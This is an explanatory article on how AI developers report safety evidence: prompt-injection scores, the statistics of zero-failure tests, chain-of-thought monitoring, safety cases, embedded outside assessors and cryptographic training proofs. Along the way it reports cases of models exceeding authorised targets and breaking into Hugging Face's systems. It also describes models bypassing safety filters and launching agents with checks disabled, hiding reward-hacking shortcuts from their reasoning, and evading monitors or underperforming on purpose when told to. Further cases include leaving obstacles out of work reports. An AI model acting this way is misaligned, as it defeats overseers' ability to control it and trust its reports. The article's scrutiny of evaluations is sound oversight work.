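| Prompts | GPT-Red generates the attacks | The attacks themselves and how many there were |
| Tools | The agent encounters content from third parties | Which tools it had and what the user had asked it to do |
| Scoring | "defender success rate averaged per defender query" | What counted as a successful attack, and who or what judged it |
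| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | The exact snapshot, and whether filters and monitors were running |
| Train-test overlap | OpenAI also used an automated attacker to train the model | How much the attacks in the test resembled those in training |

The missing information about overlap matters most here because, if GPT-Red attacked Astra throughout its training, a high score may mainly show that Astra has learned to resist GPT-Red. A human attacker might try something GPT-Red never does. OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, run attacks, which helps address this worry.

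OpenAI was more careful in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Half of the prompts in its fixed set came from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, and it published 95% confidence intervals for the results. It could have reported uncertainty and overlap with training data for the injection tests too.

Overlap is a more familiar problem in tests of ability. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the questions in a 1,000-question exam, but 200 of them were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. Its expected score is

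(200 + 0.6 × 800) / 1,000 = 68%

Readers cannot tell from the score that eight of those points came from memory. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index earned the point for disclosing overlap between training data and test questions, partly because developers do not know the full extent of it. Searching the training data for test questions misses the same kinds of material as searching it for a novel, and the developer may also have trained on synthetic data from another model that had memorised the test.

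However, the developer can describe the search it did. It could publish the matching rule and give separate scores for the questions that matched and those that didn't. In the example, the model would score 100% on the matching questions and 60% on the others, and readers would know which figure to use. Models that can search the web during an exam may also find the answers online. Anthropic publishes the blocklist it used for one well-known exam, Humanity's Last Exam.

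The exact version of the model can also change a result completely. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing biological disasters, tested several configurations with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the outer filters rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was therefore true or false depending on which variant someone tested and when.

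Anthropic deals with this by stating in each section of its card whether it tested Fable or Mythos, and by using the final snapshots unless it says otherwise. Comparisons across cards are still unreliable. OpenAI warns that its policies, datasets and grading methods change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare new scores with those in older cards.

### What zero failures can prove

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will attack a target it isn't authorised to attack. The test uses a honeypot, a target set up as bait. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time. It doesn't give the number of attempts alongside these percentages, or make clear whether Astra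 also ran without safeguards.

Even a small test could show that Astra had improved. If Astra still failed 48% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent attempts would be 0.52^20, or about two in a million. But 20 attempts would provide very little evidence about rare failures.

To see how little, suppose the model's true failure rate is p and the testers make n independent attempts. The chance that they see no failures at all is

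(1 − p)^n

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 attempts, p is about 0.3%. A model that fails on 3,000 of every million similar requests would have about a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million similar requests |
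|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But a developer would need about three million attempts without a failure to support the claim "less than one failure in a million". An attempt can be a long hacking exercise, so that would be very expensive.

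For the same reason, a percentage needs to be reported with the number of attempts. One failure in 476 attacks and 42 failures in 20,000 both give a success rate of 99.79%. But the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from almost zero to about 1.2% in the smaller test, and from about 0.15% to 0.28% in the larger one.

The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of real ones, which they seldom are. OpenAI built one of its main sets of safety tests from difficult conversations that its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use. Other tests are easier than real use, because users ask for things that no tester thought of.

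Attackers can also keep trying. If each injection attack has a 0.21% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9979^n

If a model resists 99.79% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000. That score may be reassuring to someone who meets a single malicious web page, but much less so to a company whose agents read thousands of them. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its jailbreak tests by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

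Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in the tests, and they warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. OpenAI counts cases in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it. It stresses that this measures only what the model writes down, so the count excludes cases in which a model recognises the test silently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores on most alignment tests should therefore worry readers, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

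Developers can reduce the gap between tests and real use by basing tests on real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In these simulations, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a particular behaviour had never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, the upper limit on its rate would be about 56 in a million. But OpenAI's engineers may use Codex differently from its customers, and the count leaves out any behaviour that doesn't trigger a flag.

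Developers can also measure a model's behaviour in use. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that it sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic found no strategic deception sustained over a long task, but successful deception is the behaviour that monitoring is most likely to miss.

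OpenAI accepts the general point. Six days after publishing the Astra card, it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also expanded its account of how the honeypot test relates to the model's training.

### Written reasoning is an incomplete record

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this record were complete, a developer could read why a model did something instead of inferring it from behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers monitor these chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the method may be fragile.

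Earlier experiments had already found omissions in models' written reasoning. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models questions with hints about the answers and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases.

Google published evidence in October 2026 that training can widen these gaps. It comes from a mistake in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the automatic checks but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*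 (2026):

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training.
- Features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that this number rose by 26%, as the number of suspicious features did. The number of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would rise about fourfold, from 112 out of 1,000 to about 459 out of 1,260.

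Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall. Comparing two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Even at the end of the faulty run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading, but the developer couldn't use the number of mentions to measure the number of shortcuts.

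Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Outsiders would like to know whether a developer penalises reasoning, and the developer can disclose this because it is a fact about training. But in this episode the penalty reached the reasoning by accident, so a developer could sincerely deny penalising reasoning and be wrong. The denial would be stronger if it included how the developer checked.

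Some models can also control what their reasoning reveals. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on CoTControl, a test of this ability, than any model current in October 2026. Google could not have disclosed this result when it released the model, however willing it was, because the test didn't exist yet.

OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. OpenAI has seen no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. Anthropic reports similar abilities in Mythos 5.1 and calls them weak evidence that the model may be harder to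 monitor.

A model's final report on its own work can also be incomplete. According to OpenAI, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of these reports. Developers that rely on models to run tests and write up the results will need to check the reports against logs of what the models did.

### Complexity as an excuse

None of these difficulties prevents a company from disclosing facts in its own records. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic knows how many parameters its model has, how much computing power it used and which datasets it bought, even if nobody can read everything in them.

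Complexity doesn't explain late reports either. Kahn and Nolan write in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google released its 2025 safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that an expert on AI governance called the report "meager". Google may have needed time to write up the tests, but it could have delayed the model until the report was ready.

Developers can publish precise results even when a model is hard to separate from the product around it, though they could cite that difficulty as a reason not to. Afridi and colleagues point out that OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system, with a fast model, a slower one that reasons for longer, and a router that chooses between them. A question like "How often does GPT-5 make things up?" therefore has no single answer, since the rate depends on which model replies and whether it can search the web. But OpenAI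 can record which model replied to each test question and publish a separate rate for each model.

Afridi and colleagues also find that OpenAI has shared less detailed technical information about newer models, even as people use them for more things. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had substantial technical reports, but for several later models, readers have to piece together the facts from product pages, release notes and system cards. A company can consolidate these documents without any scientific advance.

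Readers can judge a company's excuse for not answering a question by what it would have to do to answer. OpenAI would only have to look up how many attacks its injection test included. Measuring how often Astra resists a new kind of attack would require an experiment, which would cost money but is possible. Establishing that Astra will never follow a hidden instruction would require a method that doesn't exist. Complexity is a good reason for silence only on the last question, and even there the company can explain what it tried.

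Companies have better reasons than complexity for withholding some details of their tests. If OpenAI published all successful attacks, criminals could copy them. Test questions also lose their value once they are on the web, because they end up in the training data of later models. But these reasons apply only to the prompts, so a company could still publish the number of prompts, the scoring rules and a few harmless examples.

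OpenAI could also publish tests it no longer uses. It has dropped two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models do so well on them that the scores are no longer informative. OpenAI would lose little by publishing them, and outsiders could judge how good its tests were. It would first have to check that the attacks no longer work on other companies' models.

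### What better reporting would look like

The claim about prompt injection could be much more informative without giving away any attacks. Here is an invented version:

> Between 3 and 9 August we made 20,000 injection attempts against the release version of the model, with the production filters switched off. The agent could read e-mail and web pages and send messages. We counted an attempt as successful if the agent took any action requested in the hidden text but not by the user. Forty-two succeeded, or 0.21% (95% interval: 0.15% to 0.28%). Half of the attempts, and 31 of the 42 successes, came from an attacker that we did not use in training.

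The last figure would be the most useful. It would mean the model failed 0.31% of the time against the unfamiliar attacker and 0.11% against the familiar one, so the overall rate would understate how often it fails against attackers whose methods are new to it. An outsider still couldn't repeat the exact test, but could build a similar one and see whether the results agreed.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from making a limited number of attempts. It doesn't account for a biased choice of attacks or a faulty scoring program. OpenAI's HealthBench error, for instance, came from a misconfigured test, and a confidence interval around the wrong score would not have revealed it. So a developer also has to state its assumptions and give evidence for them. If it assumes that the scoring program catches nearly all successful attacks, it could have people check a random sample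 of the program's decisions.

Assumptions matter even more when a company sums up its evidence in a word or two. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and it repeated the new estimate in the card for Mythos 5.1. It says recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But readers can't tell how large the change is, because neither term corresponds to a stated range of probabilities.

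A safety case is a more ambitious way to present such a judgment. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, showing how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion and which assumptions the argument depends on. Engineers used safety cases for railways and nuclear plants long before anyone applied them to AI.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes one that Google DeepMind made for Gemini models. It concerns "scheming", which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's. The argument goes roughly like this:

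1. To scheme successfully, a model must be able to work out facts about its own situation and get around the people and programs that oversee it.
2. A set of tests measures whether the model can reason well enough to do these things.
3. The Gemini models in question did not succeed on the tests.
4. They are therefore very unlikely to be capable of scheming successfully once they are in use.

Setting the argument out in steps lets critics question each one. They can ask whether a model could cause serious harm without one of these abilities, perhaps because oversight in a real office is weaker than in the tests. They can also ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, or whether the model might have failed on purpose. Google could reply that failing on purpose without being noticed takes much the same abilities that the model seems to lack, but a critic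 would want evidence from outside those tests.

The structure also makes it easier to see how doubts add up. In a long report without it, each doubt may look too small to matter. If a reader is 90% confident in each of the first three steps, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be only about 73% confident that all three hold (0.9³ = 0.729). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but this argument wouldn't establish it with the confidence that "very unlikely" suggests.

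Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon contains some of these elements. Its assessment of the risk of losing control of the model has separate parts for the main findings, the scope and the key assumptions, which take up about three pages. Readers can therefore dispute specific statements, but they would still need access to Google's evidence to verify many of them.

A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong. The company that writes it wants to release the model, and it chooses which objections to answer. One remedy is to have other people build the strongest case for the opposite conclusion, and to publish both cases.

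The argument from inability will also stop working as models improve. OpenAI has found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to, so a safety case for a model like Astra couldn't rest on the claim that it can't hide what it does. OpenAI would have to argue that its other safeguards would stop the model, or that the model doesn't tend to hide things unless told to. The second claim is particularly hard to support with tests, because a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

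## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

A developer may have good reasons not to publish the evidence needed to check its safety case. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the information could help malicious actors, and some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show the evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. An outsider who works inside a company on these terms is called an embedded assessor.

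When an outside assessor works inside an AI company, the public has to trust the assessor instead of the company. How much the public should trust the assessor depends on what the assessor saw and who could stop it from publishing.

### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | Claims it can settle | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending requests to the model | That the model can do a task, or that it gave a dangerous answer | That it can't do a task; how the company trained it |
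| Inspecting the weights and internal activity | How many parameters the model has; whether two products use the same weights; what it does without outer filters | Which documents it learned from; how it behaved earlier in training |
| Reading training records and internal documents | Whether training penalised the model's written reasoning; when the company ran a test; whether staff followed the safety framework | Anything the company didn't record; what the model will do in new situations |

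When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, sending requests to the model wasn't enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

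Testing a finished model also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring, which nobody can examine by querying the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it signed up as an embedded assessor seven weeks later, but the break-in is good evidence for the argument.

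### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started hosting outside assessors, beginning with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but they have less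 access and more limited rights to publish.

The older terms were much more restrictive. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the part about misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's August risk report, they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review. It didn't veto or redact anything, but if it had used the veto, readers might never have learned of the review.

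On 5 November, METR published its first long investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The news site Bot Mutiny summarises the work in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

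METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a far wider right than the narrow one it announced in October. METR had started work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The early start may also explain why METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, a limitation that Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

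METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

A committee of the British Parliament asked to see what had been redacted from METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give MPs the unredacted version, because the information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

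The secrecy is understandable here, since a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would be very useful to a competitor. But Anthropic could let a second assessor read the full report in confidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. That would test METR's judgment without revealing the details to competitors.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

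- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal activity during training.

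The assessors work within agreed scopes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Transluce gives an unusually full account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so they can be compared with those of METR's investigation at Anthropic:

| | METR's investigation at Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Selected internal tests of alignment |
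| Who decides on access | Anthropic | OpenAI, including on requests for more |
| Duration | Eleven weeks, from August 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What the company may withhold | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
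| What the assessor may disclose about this | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about it. This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise during internal use. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but the public will not see everything it receives.

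Apollo's work covers internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo considers the right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential. Under further terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

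The terms are stricter for conversations. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish facts that the company never wrote down.

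Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

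Nobody had defined "employee-like". Most employees can't read everything in their company either, but it would be very unusual for an employee to be allowed to speak only to approved colleagues. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

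### What assessors have confirmed and corrected

Transluce's pilot will run into January 2027 and Apollo's until at least March, so the current evidence comes from earlier work, most of which METR did at Anthropic. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but objected to how the company reached or worded them.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no" in its summary. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

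The August report led to a more important correction. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. METR could also read the private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

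According to Brinsa, METR used the private report's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

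Anthropic's public sentence was specific and may have been true, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed.

Better access didn't settle whether the models had crossed the threshold of two, though, even for people who have read the redacted evidence. METR's main estimate in the November report was 1.9, but Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

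Assessors have also found problems that companies had missed. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks trying to get past the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times. METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on the OpenAI test.

### Bank examiners and financial auditors

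Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Financial auditors are the other obvious comparison. The table sets the usual American arrangements beside METR's:

| | Bank examiner | Financial auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | A government regulator | The company's audit committee | Anthropic |
| Paid by | The regulator, largely from compulsory fees on banks | The company | METR's own funders |
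| Access to records | A legal right | Agreed with the company, but the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts | Agreed with the company, which can end it |
| If the company misbehaves | The regulator can order changes or impose fines | The auditor can object publicly or resign | METR can publish |
| If the work is careless | The regulator answers to the government | Investors can sue, and a regulator can punish the auditor | METR's reputation suffers |
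| Judged against | Banking law and rules | Accounting and auditing standards | No agreed standard of safety |
| What the public sees | Usually no examination report | A short opinion | Conclusions and unredacted evidence |

Unlike auditors, METR takes no fee from the company it examines, and it publishes far more than a bank examiner does. The comparison with banking fails on enforcement, however. A regulator can force a bank to act when an examiner finds it hiding losses, while METR depends on embarrassment, much as the White House commitments did. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it whenever it chose.

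Gyges also argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally count as conflicted. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account, but the ties would still be a reason to keep particular people off particular assessments. OpenAI's protocols have a section on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods.

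The lack of standards is a deeper problem than the friendships. An auditor can compare a company's reported revenue with rules on what counts as revenue, but an AI assessor has no comparable rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She wants assessors to act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Outside experts could then form their own views of the risk and judge whether the assessor was any good.

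Investors can accept a short audit opinion partly because auditors must follow standards and can be sued. AI assessors have neither safeguard, so they need to show more of their evidence than auditors do. In the November report, METR could show less than half of the evidence it considered most informative.

Some professional rules for outside assessors are emerging. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for how they operate, and Transluce will use it to describe its own working conditions. This will help readers compare how freely different assessors worked, but the standard does not specify how safe a model has to be.

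### Objections, and proposals to make evaluators compulsory

Companies choose their own assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff members whom Transluce sends. Screening people for security risks is reasonable, but a company could also pick lenient assessors, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's record is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic gave it much deeper access three months after it criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. METR also does not need the companies' money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Neither fact shows what would happen if a report threatened to delay a major release.

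Few people can do this work. METR is assessing Anthropic and OpenAI in the same period, and in the spring it also examined Google and Meta for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it may miss that problem at several companies. Large firms such as Accenture could supply more staff, but EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

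Assessors can also leak secrets, and one that works for several competitors is an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. In May they tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Assessors can reduce the danger by working on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce will, but then they depend on the company for their tools as well.

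A law could address several of these objections together. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the proposal would also bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient evaluator. California's SB 53, by comparison, requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

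Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would require evaluators inside frontier companies, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Such a law would prevent a company from dismissing an assessor for an unwelcome report, and careful companies would no longer carry burdens that their competitors avoid. The proposal would require little change at Anthropic, which has already adopted the practice of having evaluators inside the company, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

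Governments could also employ the assessors directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. It also warns about details of the framework it reviews. A federal agency would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. A developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would do little more than delay releases.

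Compulsory assessment could entitle a regulator to the redacted evidence. It wouldn't create the missing safety standards or, by itself, entitle the public to that evidence. The British committee had to ask Anthropic for METR's full report as a favour, but a regulator with the powers of a bank supervisor could demand it.

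## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about how a model was trained

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust assessors as well as companies, because it lets a developer prove some statements about private data to anyone who wants to check. But so far, researchers have proved facts about training only for models much smaller than the leading ones, or for a small part of the training.

### Committing to a dataset

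The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash, commonly 32 bytes long. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

A developer with a billion documents can combine their hashes in a hash tree, or Merkle tree:

1. It hashes every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
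3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, this takes 30 rounds.

The developer then publishes the root before training. This 32-byte value is a cryptographic commitment, which commits the developer to the entire dataset without revealing it. If the developer later adds, deletes or alters a document, the data will no longer match the root.

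Suppose a novelist asks whether her book is in the dataset, and it is. The developer sends her 30 hashes, one for each round. She hashes her own copy, combines the result with the first of the 30, hashes that, and repeats this with the rest. If the final result matches the published root, her book was in the committed set. The proof takes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, and she learns almost nothing about the other documents.

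It is harder to prove that a book is absent from the training data. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) notes that Merkle trees can't directly prove absence while keeping the other data secret. The developer could sort the documents by hash and show the novelist the two entries her book would fall between, but it would also have to prove that it had sorted the whole list correctly.

Even a valid proof that the book is in the set leaves a lot open:

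- **Did the developer train on this set?** It could commit to one dataset and train on another.
- **Did it use other data too?** *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, gives the example of a developer that trains on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards.
- **Does the set contain a reworded copy?** A pirated scan with one misread letter has a different hash, so the novelist's copy wouldn't match it.

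Researchers have several ways to answer the questions about which data the developer used. None of them solves the problem of reworded copies.

### Training logs that a verifier partly re-runs

A developer can connect a dataset to a model by keeping a log of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training steps from the saved weights, and compares the result with the next saved weights. Small differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance.

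Suppose the log has 1,000 intervals and the verifier re-runs 30 of them, chosen at random, which takes 3% of the original computation. If the developer faked 100 intervals, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If it faked only one, the chance is 3%.

Proof-of-learning was meant to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a forger can invent a series of saved weights and then make tiny changes to the training examples until training on them appears to lead from each set of weights to the next. This takes less work than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argued that the scheme was weaker than people believed.

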